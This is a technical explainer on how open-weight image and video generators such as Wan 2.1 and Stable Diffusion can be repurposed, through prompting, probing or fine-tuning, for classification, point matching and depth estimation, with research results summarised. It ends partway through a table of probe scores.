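# Unadvertised capabilities of open-weight image and video generators

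## What is an unadvertised capability, and how do image and video generators work?

In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a model that turns written descriptions into short videos. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Wan 2.1 to measure depth and pick out objects in existing footage. The retrained model, GenCeption, matched or beat specialised systems on several standard tests. Alibaba's release documents don't present Wan as a tool for either task.

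Image and video generators are neural networks that produce pictures or clips, usually from a text prompt. In a process called generative pretraining, developers train them on large collections of images and video solely to produce more like them. Developers mostly offer the trained models as tools for making content. Many generators are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Researchers have used these models to classify objects, estimate depth, outline the things in a scene, estimate physical quantities and control robots. How surprising these uses are depends on what the network has to compute during training.

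### How a latent diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, developers mix random noise into real images and adjust the network until it can separate the two. The model then generates a new image by starting with only noise and removing it over repeated steps.

Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, which became the basis of the Stable Diffusion image generators. The design starts with a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns it back into an image that looks the same to a viewer.

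The compression saves computing power and changes what the generator learns in training. Most of the information in an image file is detail that nobody notices. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) measured this for a model of small photographs. The model needed 1.78 bits per colour value to describe an image to within about one brightness level in 255, and another 1.97 bits to describe the imperceptible remainder. Rombach and colleagues argue that once an autoencoder has removed most of that remainder, the generator is left to learn the "semantic and conceptual composition of the data".

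Wan works the same way, but compresses video in time as well as in height and width. Its autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight each and time by a factor of about four, and replaces the 3 colour values at each position with 16 learned values (Alibaba's Wan Team, *Wan*, 2025). This reduces an 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels from roughly 224 million numbers to 4.8 million.

The next step is the noising. In the formulation of Ho and colleagues, written here for latents, a noisy version of $z$ is

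$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, $t$ is a step between 1 and 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At small $t$ the latent is almost clean; at the last step almost nothing of it survives. The network receives $z_t$, the step $t$ and an encoded caption $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the following loss small:

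$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over training examples, noise draws and steps, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences.

Wan and many other recent models use a close relative, flow matching. Here the noisy latent lies on a straight line between noise and data, $z_t = t\,z + (1-t)\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. The network predicts the velocity along that line, which is simply $z - \epsilon$:

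$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|u_\theta(z_t,c,t) - (z-\epsilon)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $u_\theta$ is the network's output. Time runs the opposite way from the earlier formula, and papers do not agree on the direction: for Wang and colleagues, who also use flow matching, $t=0$ means a clean latent. To make a video, Wan starts from noise, follows the predicted velocity in about 50 small steps, and decodes the final latent.

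Wan makes these predictions with a transformer, the architecture also used in language models. (Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, an older convolutional design.) Wan's transformer cuts the latent into small patches, 75,600 for the clip described above, and passes them through a stack of layers. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, has 40 layers, and the smaller one, with 1.3 billion, has 30. In every layer, the network can update each patch using information from all the others, across the frame and across time.

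Text enters by cross-attention. A separate language network turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, and each patch takes in a weighted mix of them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The model computes $Q$ from the patches and $K$ and $V$ from the caption. The vectors being compared have length $d$, and softmax turns their match scores into weights that add up to one. These weights link words to places in the picture.

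Wan's captions contain a good deal of visual information. The Wan Team wrote them with a captioning model trained on data about object counts, left-right and up-down relations, camera angles and fine-grained categories, and used an existing object detector to check the counts. It is therefore not quite accurate to say that Wan was "trained only to generate", because some of what it contains about number and position probably came from text that other vision systems helped to produce.

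### Why removing noise could require knowledge of objects and space

Predicting noise sounds like a narrow technical task, but it is the same task as predicting the clean image. Anyone who has the noisy latent and a guess at the noise can subtract one from the other. In the formulation of Ho and colleagues the implied clean latent is

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

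and for flow matching, as *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) sets out, it is $\hat z = z_t + (1-t)\,u_\theta$. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the best possible answer under a squared-error loss: $\mathbb{E}[z \mid z_t]$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is.

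The information needed to estimate that average depends on the noise level. With little noise, a patch and its neighbours contain nearly all of it, and smoothing would be enough. With 95 per cent noise and a caption about a cup on a table, neighbouring patches provide almost no information, so the model can reduce its error only by using regularities that span the whole frame. For example, cups stand on surfaces, near things hide far things, and a row of identical chairs shrinks with distance. In video, the regularities also extend over time, since an object that passes behind a pillar usually comes out on the other side.

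Observations of the generating process fit this account. Ho and colleagues decoded the implied clean image at each step and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. When they completed the same heavily noised face several times, the results shared only broad attributes. *CAST* (2026) tracks the implied clean image in three recent open-weight image generators using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The score climbed steeply and then levelled off, with the sharpest bend about 11 per cent of the way through the run for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent for FLUX.2-dev. The main layout was already visible at that point. However, CLIP measures fit to the caption, not geometry, so these figures are better evidence of when the right content appears than of when the geometry becomes correct.

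None of this proves that a generator computes anything like a depth map. The loss contains no term for depth or object identity. Two networks that remove noise equally well have the same loss, even if one stores depth in a single layer and the other relies on many correlations between textures and edges. In *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) suggests that one model of the world might serve both synthesis, which draws observations $o$ given a state of the world $s$, or $p(o \mid s)$, and perception, which infers the state from the observations, or $p(s \mid o)$. But Sminchisescu, who also co-authored the GenCeption paper, warns that a video model may learn how scenes evolve and still leave the physical factors behind them "entangled or inaccessible to control". The mathematics gives a reason to look for such knowledge, but only experiments can show whether a generator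 has it in usable form.

### What counts as unadvertised

An unadvertised capability is something a model can do, or can be made to do with little effort, that its release documents neither list as a use nor describe testing. Two readers with the same documents should agree on whether a capability is unadvertised, because they only have to look for it among the uses and tests described in the technical report and model page.

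A developer may know about a capability it does not advertise. Outsiders can't easily establish what a company knew, and a capability's absence from a document is poor evidence that the company was unaware of it. The Wan Team, for example, wrote in a passage about animating still images that pretraining gave their model "a robust foundation for both spatial and temporal understanding". An unadvertised capability also need not surprise anyone. Researchers had already converted Stable Diffusion into a depth estimator, named Marigold, and a specialist who read the Wan report in 2025 could reasonably have guessed that Wan could be converted too.

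The weakest part of the definition is the word "cheaply". With enough further training, almost any large network could learn to estimate depth, and it would be odd to credit the original model with the result. For the depth comparison, Wang and colleagues used about 8,100 synthetic videos, whereas Wan itself was trained on billions of images and videos. Their general recipe ran for 15,000 training steps on 256 of Google's specialised chips. That is much less compute than pretraining takes but still well beyond a hobbyist's resources, so a claim about an unadvertised capability ought to include how much further training was used.

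Wan is an example of what a release typically advertises. The technical report covers eight tasks: generating video from text, generating video from a still image, editing video, generating images, putting a particular person into a video, controlling the camera, generating in real time, and adding sound. The model page, Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-T2V-14B* (2025), names five of them.

The tests match the list. Alibaba's own benchmark, Wan-Bench, has 1,035 prompts and 14 measures, grouped under motion quality, image quality and how closely the video follows the prompt. The larger Wan model scored 0.939 for physical plausibility, just ahead of the 0.933 of OpenAI's Sora, and 0.590 for placing objects where the prompt asked, where no rival scored above 0.518. Both measures grade a finished video, though they could be mistaken for tests of the model's physical and spatial knowledge. The grader is another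 model, Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about the clip. The team also used a separate optical-flow network to measure motion. Because they were judging a video generator, they had no reason to test whether Wan could do these jobs itself. They also reported results from a public leaderboard of video quality and from more than 700 comparison tasks scored by people.

Depth appears in the report as an input. One editing function accepts a depth map, an image that records how far away each point is, and generates a video to fit it. Another does the same with body poses. The reverse task, producing a depth map from a video, is depth estimation, which the report neither offers nor tests. The stated limitations are loss of fine detail in large movements, heavy computing requirements, and weak performance in specialised fields such as education and medicine. The Wan Team invite others to develop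 the model further to remedy the last of these. Under the definition, this invitation does not advertise a capability, because it gives a reader no particular ability to plan for.

### Three routes to a hidden ability

Latent abilities are those that ordinary use does not show, and elicitation is any procedure for getting a model to show the most it can do. There are three main ways to do this with image and video generators, and they differ in how much effort they take and in what a success proves.

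Prompting is the least demanding way to test for an unadvertised capability. The user supplies a picture and asks for an output that would contain the answer, such as an animation of a photograph in which one object turns solid red and everything else turns black. If the model produces this, the red area is a segmentation of the object. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the ability must already have been there. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the wording may have failed to elicit it.

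To probe a network, the researcher freezes it, passes real images through it with a chosen amount of noise, and records the activations, which are the intermediate numbers at some layer. The researcher then trains a small model to predict the quantity of interest from these activations. For depth, the model can be as simple as $\hat d = w^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector for one patch, $\hat d$ is the estimated depth there, and $w$ and $b$ are the only fitted numbers. If such a simple formula gives accurate depth on new scenes, the activations contained depth information in an accessible form. A probe alone cannot show whether the generator uses this information when it produces a picture.

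*FantasyWorld* (2025), a system for generating scenes with consistent geometry, uses frozen activations of this kind. It keeps the first 16 layers of Wan 2.1 unchanged and feeds their output to a new branch that predicts geometry. An earlier plot of the main directions of variation in the activations had shown clearer spatial structure in deeper layers, even at a fixed noise level. The design suggests that geometry is accessible in the activations, but it doesn't measure how accessible, because visible structure in a plot is weaker evidence than a probe's error on unseen scenes, and a large trained branch can compute much of the geometry itself.

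The third route, fine-tuning, continues the training on a new task. It usually gives the best scores but leaves the most doubt about where the ability came from, because the network also learns from the new data. The change to the model can be small. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside them. GenCeption made larger changes. Wang and colleagues fed the network the clean latent of an existing video in place of noise, replaced the 50 steps with a single pass, reversed the sign of the output so that it lay closer to a clean latent, and trained the model to produce its answers as ordinary colour video, with depth shown as shades of grey.

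### What open weights allow

Prompting is the only method that works through an API, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users send requests and receive finished pictures. The developer can block requests or outputs, keep records, and withdraw the model. Google's video generator Veo 3 is closed in this way, so outsiders can study it only through its videos. Results from Veo 3 are evidence of what this kind of model can do, but they don't establish what any particular downloadable model can do.

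A person who holds the weights can feed the network any latent at any noise level, read its raw prediction before it becomes a picture, record every layer's output, remove layers, and train the rest. Every change that produced GenCeption required access to the weights. Releasing weights is irreversible in practice, because a developer can correct or retire a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded copies. Wan-AI's page for the larger model has shown 99,976 downloads in a month and links to community software for LoRA training. The smaller model needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, and makes a five-second clip in about four minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card.

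The Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. The model page adds that users must not share content that breaks the law, harms people, spreads misinformation or targets the vulnerable. These rules are for people who publish what they generate, and they apply poorly to someone who uses the weights to analyse footage and publishes nothing.

A model can have open weights without being fully open. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how much developers disclose, found downloadable weights and an open licence for the successor model Wan 2.2, but no training code and no datasheet describing the training data. This makes latent abilities harder to study. Footage collected from the internet may well include depth maps, segmentation overlays and recordings of robots. Without a record of the data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an ability arose from learning to generate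 ordinary video or from examples of the task itself.

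## How can a model trained to generate images recognise and match objects?

Anyone with an image generator's weights can use it to test which of several captions makes a given picture most likely, even though the model has no output for naming what the picture shows.

Using an image generator to recognise objects is an old idea called generative classification. An ordinary, discriminative classifier models $p(\text{class}\mid\text{image})$ directly. A generative classifier models $p(\text{image}\mid\text{class})$ for each class and picks the class with the highest value. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2020) reported that researchers had still applied such classifiers only to very simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and tiny photographs. In March 2023, two groups showed that text-to-image diffusion models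 could classify ordinary photographs without further training.

### From noise-prediction errors to a label

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, start from Bayes' rule. Let $z$ be the latent of a photograph and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the candidate captions, such as "a photo of a Samoyed". The probability of caption $c_i$ given the photograph is

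$$p(c_i\mid z)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(z\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(z\mid c_j)} .$$

If there is no reason to favour one caption in advance, the $p(c)$ terms are equal and cancel. The most probable caption is then the one with the highest likelihood $p_\theta(z\mid c_i)$.

A diffusion model cannot supply that likelihood directly. It could have arrived at $z$ through any sequence of noisier latents $z_1,\dots,z_T$, with $T=1{,}000$, and the likelihood adds up all of these routes. The usual way round this is a variational bound, which is a quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood and is much easier to estimate. Write $q$ for the fixed process that adds noise, and $z_0$ for $z$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

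$$\log p_\theta(z\mid c)=\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(z_{1:T}\mid z)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(z_{1:T}\mid z)}\right].$$

The right-hand side splits into one term for each step. Nearly all of these terms compare two normal distributions, the ideal denoising step and the model's own, and the comparison comes down to a weighted squared error in predicting the noise. Li and colleagues drop the weights and a small leftover term, which gives

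$$\log p_\theta(z\mid c)\;\approx\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every caption, and the rest is the training loss measured on one image with one caption. The predicted label is therefore the caption with the lowest noise-prediction error:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_i)\big\|^2 .$$

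This caption is not guaranteed to be the most probable one, because the gap between the bound and the likelihood can differ between captions, and dropping the weights also changes the quantity being compared. The evidence for the method is its test scores.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the photograph shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog that looks rather like a Samoyed. Each row is one random draw of noise at one step, and each entry is the average squared error per latent value.

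| Step $t$ | "Great Pyrenees" | "Samoyed" | "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| 400 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| 600 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| 800 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.149 |

"Great Pyrenees" has the lowest average, so that is the label. The row for step 800 alone would have given the wrong breed. The errors within a column differ by almost 0.3, while the averages for the two dogs differ by only about 0.002. If each caption had its own random noise, the variation in that noise could easily hide the difference between the breeds. Li and colleagues therefore score every caption against the same noisy latents. Clark and Jaini (2023) found in the other paper from that month, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, that sharing the noise cut the number of samples needed roughly a hundredfold.

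Every entry takes one run of the network, so the example needs $3\times4=12$ runs, and $C$ captions with $N$ draws each need $C\times N$. For the 37 breeds in a standard set of pet photographs, 250 draws each would take 9,250 runs. Li and colleagues reduced this to 2,050 by scoring every breed 25 times, keeping the five with the lowest errors, and scoring those another 225 times. That took 18 seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card. A picture from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, took about 1,000 seconds. A conventional classifier needs only one run. Clark and Jaini accept that their method is not a practical classifier, but value it as a way to measure what a generator has learned.

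### What the 2023 experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has open weights, on eight image collections. The test was zero-shot, meaning nobody had trained the model to classify. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures it chose the right category 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. A small version of CLIP, the image-text scoring model, reached 58.2 per cent, and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 reached 76.8 per cent. Stable Diffusion scored 87.3 per cent on pets but only 26.4 per cent on aircraft types, and OpenCLIP beat it on all eight collections.

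The result depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the answer from the model. A separate classifier trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion scored only 18.9 per cent on ImageNet. Another, trained on the generator's internal activations using the full set of labelled ImageNet photographs, reached 56.6 per cent. The headline figure involved some tuning, because the team chose between two ways of measuring the error for each dataset. However, only 3.4 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures would have passed the filters that Stable Diffusion's developers applied to its training data, so most of them were unlike what the model had learned from.

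Clark and Jaini ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Imagen, a closed Google model that they could study because they worked at Google DeepMind. On ImageNet, Stable Diffusion scored 61.9 per cent and Imagen 62.7. The largest public CLIP model scored 75.1, or 63.4 when it was given the same 64-by-64 pictures as Imagen. On photographs of house numbers, Imagen scored 62.7 per cent and Stable Diffusion 13.4, which is close to guessing. Imagen is also good at drawing legible text, which Stable Diffusion does badly, and this suggests that skill in drawing carries over to recognition. Picture size probably explains part of the gap, because shrinking ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 cut Stable Diffusion's accuracy to 15.5 per cent.

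### Shape bias and human-like errors

To a person, a picture of a cat with elephant skin still shows a cat. Many neural networks label it an elephant. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used pictures of this kind to measure shape bias, which is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers that name the shape}}{\text{answers that name the shape or the texture}} .$$

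People average 96 per cent. Stable Diffusion scored 93, and two closed Google generators, Imagen and Parti, scored 99 and 92. Among discriminative models, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 21, and ViT-22B, which has 22 billion parameters, scored 87.

The formula leaves out answers that name neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still make many mistakes. Clark and Jaini found that Stable Diffusion classified 72.5 per cent of such pictures correctly and Imagen 84.4 per cent.

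Jaini and colleagues also tested whether the generators misclassify the same images as people do. They compared the models' errors with records of 90 people classifying 17 sets of distorted images, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Imagen scored 0.31, the highest of any model but well below the agreement between two people. Stable Diffusion scored 0.26, the same as ViT-22B and slightly below CLIP's best score. Only Imagen, a closed model, therefore supports the claim of unusually human-like errors, but the finding about shape also holds for Stable Diffusion, which is open.

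Learning to generate may not be the main cause of the shape bias. Training on noisy images could also produce it, because noise destroys fine detail first and texture is mostly fine detail. When the team trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 per cent, but its accuracy on the distorted images fell from 56 to 43 per cent. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti builds images piece by piece, with no noising process, and still had a shape bias of 92 per cent.

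### Matching points between pictures

Some editing tools built on diffusion models can turn a dog into a cat without changing its pose. To do that, the network has to put the cat's eyes where the dog's eyes were. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) therefore reasoned in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* that the network's activations might show which points in two pictures correspond.

Their method, DIFT, adds a chosen amount of noise to each picture, runs the frozen network once, and records the activations at one layer. The noise is necessary because the network has only ever learned from noisy inputs. After averaging over several draws of noise, every location $p$ in picture $i$ has a vector $F_i(p)$. The match for a point $p_1$ in the first picture is the location in the second picture whose vector points in the most similar direction:

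$$p_2=\arg\max_{p}\;\frac{F_1(p_1)\cdot F_2(p)}{\|F_1(p_1)\|\,\|F_2(p)\|} .$$

Nothing here involves training, not even a probe, but it does require the weights.

The main test was SPair-71k, which has 12,234 test pairs of pictures showing different objects of the same kind, such as two bicycles. A match counts as correct if its distance from the true point is no more than a tenth of the object's longer side. Stable Diffusion 2.1 placed 59.5 per cent of points correctly, against 41.4 for OpenCLIP, which had learned from much the same collection of captioned images. To separate the effect of training method from that of data, Tang and colleagues also compared two networks trained on exactly the same unlabelled ImageNet pictures. The diffusion model scored 52.0 per cent and DINO, which learns by comparing whole images, scored 36.7. This is good evidence that generative training itself helps.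 Tang and colleagues conjecture that a loss with a target at every pixel forces the network to keep useful information about every part of the image.

The layer and noise level were chosen using SPair-71k's correct answers, but Stable Diffusion's features beat the rival features across a wide range of noise levels. More noise and earlier layers work better for matching parts by meaning, such as one animal's ear with another's, while less noise and later layers work better for matching two views of the same object. The same approach could also track objects through video. The ImageNet diffusion model scored 75.7 on a standard tracking test, compared with 71.2 for the best competing method trained on video. One pass on a large picture takes about 0.2 seconds, roughly as long as OpenCLIP takes.

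Later generators have improved on these scores. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports better matching from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two newer open-weight models, than from DIFT or DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*, Choi (2026) found that matching patches change in similar ways as the noise level varies, so several noise levels together contain cues that a single level lacks. Researchers now routinely use the original test to compare frozen features, as in *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026).

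Researchers who want the best results now usually add something to the generator. For example, *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) describes a matching system that combines the open weights of FLUX.2-klein with features from DINOv3 and trains the combination for the task. *DIFFCZSL* (2026) treats diffusion features as a poor fit for directly recognising pairs such as "wet dog", and instead uses them to guide the training of a recogniser based on CLIP. Scores from such hybrids are weaker evidence of what the generator could do by itself.

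### Who did what to whom: tests of composition

A model can recognise "dog" and "person" and still confuse a sitting dog beside a standing person with a standing dog beside a sitting person. The ability to handle such combinations is called compositionality, and generators did better at it in early tests. Li and colleagues used Winoground, a test in which two captions contain the same words in a different order and the model must match each to its picture. Stable Diffusion got 38.5 per cent right and OpenCLIP 33.0, while guessing would get 25 and people get 89.5. The two models share a text encoder, so the advantage must come from how Stable Diffusion connects words to the picture. Clark and Jaini found that Stable Diffusion could tell which of two objects had which colour 85 per cent of the time when the caption described both, but did no better than guessing on captions about position.

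Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in a much wider study, *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, beat every CLIP model at judging position, but CLIP was usually better at recognising objects and counting. Although Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is much better than the earlier two versions at drawing complicated scenes, it averaged 39 per cent across the tasks, against 43 per cent for the earlier ones.

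Much of that shortfall came from the scoring procedure. Clark and Jaini had already found that giving some noise levels more weight than others improved results. Jeong and colleagues learned the weights from 5 per cent of each dataset and used another 5 per cent for checking. On one test of matching properties to objects, this raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 63 to 98 per cent without changing the network. At very low noise the caption barely affected the model's predictions, and at very high noise the model overwrote the picture, so only the levels in between were informative. Learning the weights requires labelled examples, so the improved scores are no longer zero-shot, but they show that the model was much more capable than its score under the default settings suggested.

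Other mistakes follow from the formula itself, which sums the error over the whole picture without marking which part the question is about. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect in Stable Diffusion 2. The classifier rejected the wrong caption 95 per cent of the time when the caption misnamed the largest object, but only 59 per cent of the time when it misnamed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's rejection rate fell from nearly 100 to 77 per cent. Changing the texture of the background cut the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent, and OpenCLIP's from 98 to 90. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same tendencies.

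Fathi and colleagues also found that the diffusion classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to give one object's property to another. Shown a strawberry and a banana, for instance, a model may choose the description "a yellow strawberry". Both usually chose the other fruit's colour, the diffusion classifier 64 per cent of the time and OpenCLIP 87 per cent. For materials, however, OpenCLIP did better, matching the property to the right object in 26 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for the diffusion classifier.

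The sensitivity to backgrounds seems to contradict the findings of Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data, including a set of bird images whose backgrounds usually match the species' habitat. On the hardest combinations of bird and background, the generative classifier scored 79.4 per cent and the best discriminative method 32.9 per cent. They argue that a generator has to model the whole picture, so it must keep learning even after the background is enough to predict the label.

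Li, Kumar and Pathak show that generative training can reduce reliance on shortcuts when the training data are equal. Fathi and colleagues compared a released text-to-image model with OpenCLIP, which has its own very large training set. The second comparison is more relevant for judging what someone could do with downloaded weights.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) and *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) apply the idea to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece. These models can compute an image's likelihood in one run per caption, as Parti did for Jaini and colleagues, so they don't need the hundreds of noisy samples used with diffusion models.

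### Can a model create what it does not understand?

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, give a reason to doubt that drawing well implies recognising well. People nearly always understand a thing before they can produce an expert version of it. A model trained directly to reproduce expert work might skip the understanding. If $g$ measures how well someone generates in task $t$ and $u$ how well they understand it, the hypothesis is

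$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a reasonably large margin and not noise. In words, a person who could produce work as good as the model's would understand it much better than the model does.

West and colleagues tested models' understanding by asking them to pick the right answer from several candidates and to answer questions about generated material. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing between answers. For images, the closed generator Midjourney produced the pictures and OpenCLIP tried to match them with captions. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 69 per cent when the wrong options were harder to tell from the right one, while people stayed accurate.

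The image experiment has a serious gap because it didn't test whether Midjourney itself could recognise images. The result shows that recognition models of 2023 performed worse than people, but not whether a generator can recognise the images it generates.

With a diffusion classifier, the network that generates images can also recognise what they show. Jeong and colleagues had each version of Stable Diffusion draw pictures from set prompts, kept those that three people all judged correct, and tested whether the same version could pick the right caption from similar ones. Drawing accuracy and recognition accuracy had a correlation of 0.77. The classifiers did better on the approved pictures than on the full set, so they were not simply recovering the prompt, as they might if a model's own pictures always looked likely under the captions that produced them. Some of the samples were tiny. For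 prompts about position, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only 6 correct pictures out of 400.

This is strong evidence that image generators can tell apart the things they draw. They also sometimes fail at both recognising and drawing the same things. The generators that Jaini and colleagues tested, for example, were poor at both with rotated objects.

The hypothesis still stands because it compares models with people. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5 per cent on Winoground, far below the human score of 89.5. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was also worse at recognition on pictures generated by other versions, scoring up to 40 percentage points lower on some tasks. Jaini and colleagues got only chance-level classification from Muse, another Google generator, even on clean pictures. They note that a different method of extracting the answers might have worked, so Muse may still have the ability.

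Newer systems build image generation and image understanding into a single model, but how well a model does at one can still differ from how well it does at the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, posed questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture, and found a persistent gap between the two kinds of answer in nine such systems. According to *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which covers more than 30 models, unified models generally do worse at standard understanding tasks than the vision-language models they are based on. Generation can also lag behind understanding. *GIR-Bench* (2025) describes unified models that often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when they draw.

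## Do generators know the depth and layout of a scene?

A model can tell a strawberry from a banana without estimating how far away they are. Distance is hard to recover from a single photograph because a small chair nearby and a large chair further off can produce the same picture. People resolve the ambiguity using what they know about the usual sizes of things and the layout of rooms and streets. Researchers have used probes and further training to test whether generators have learned this too.

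### What probes find inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, probed Stable Diffusion 1.4 as it generated images. The model had been trained without explicit depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and discarded the unusable ones, such as corrupted images and flat comic art, which left 617. Generated images have no true depth to measure, so the researchers labeled them with two existing vision models, using MiDaS to estimate relative depth and TRACER to mark the most eye-catching object.

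The probes were linear, with one set of weights applied at every position in a layer. Chen and colleagues trained them on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371. For the object they scored the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the labelled region $B$ with the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. At the last step the average was 0.85. For depth, the root mean squared error was 0.47. That number means little until it is set against a control, and the same probes on a network with random weights managed at best a Dice of 0.30 and an error of 0.95.

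Most of this information was present early. By step 5 the probes scored 0.84 and 0.53, although the picture still looked like noise. MiDaS, given the same unfinished pictures, failed until about step 11. Chen and colleagues also probed the autoencoder at step 5, and the scores were much worse, at 0.15 and 0.96. The noisy latent therefore didn't contain the layout in any simple form, and the denoising network must have computed it.

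The team also tested whether the generator uses this information. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally, then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new position, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the finished pictures overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar change to the depth activations reduced the error against the shifted depth map from 1.02 to 0.63. The match is partial, and the team used MiDaS and TRACER both to make the labels and to score the results, but the experiment shows that these activations help determine where things appear in the picture.

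In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used linear classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about two marked regions, $A$ and $B$, in real photographs with human or sensor annotations. They extracted Stable Diffusion's activations with the DIFT procedure and averaged them over each region to get vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. Each classifier took the difference $v_A-v_B$ as input, or its absolute value when the order of the regions didn't matter. They trained each classifier on 400 photographs.

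The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Do they lie on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
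| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are their planes perpendicular? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
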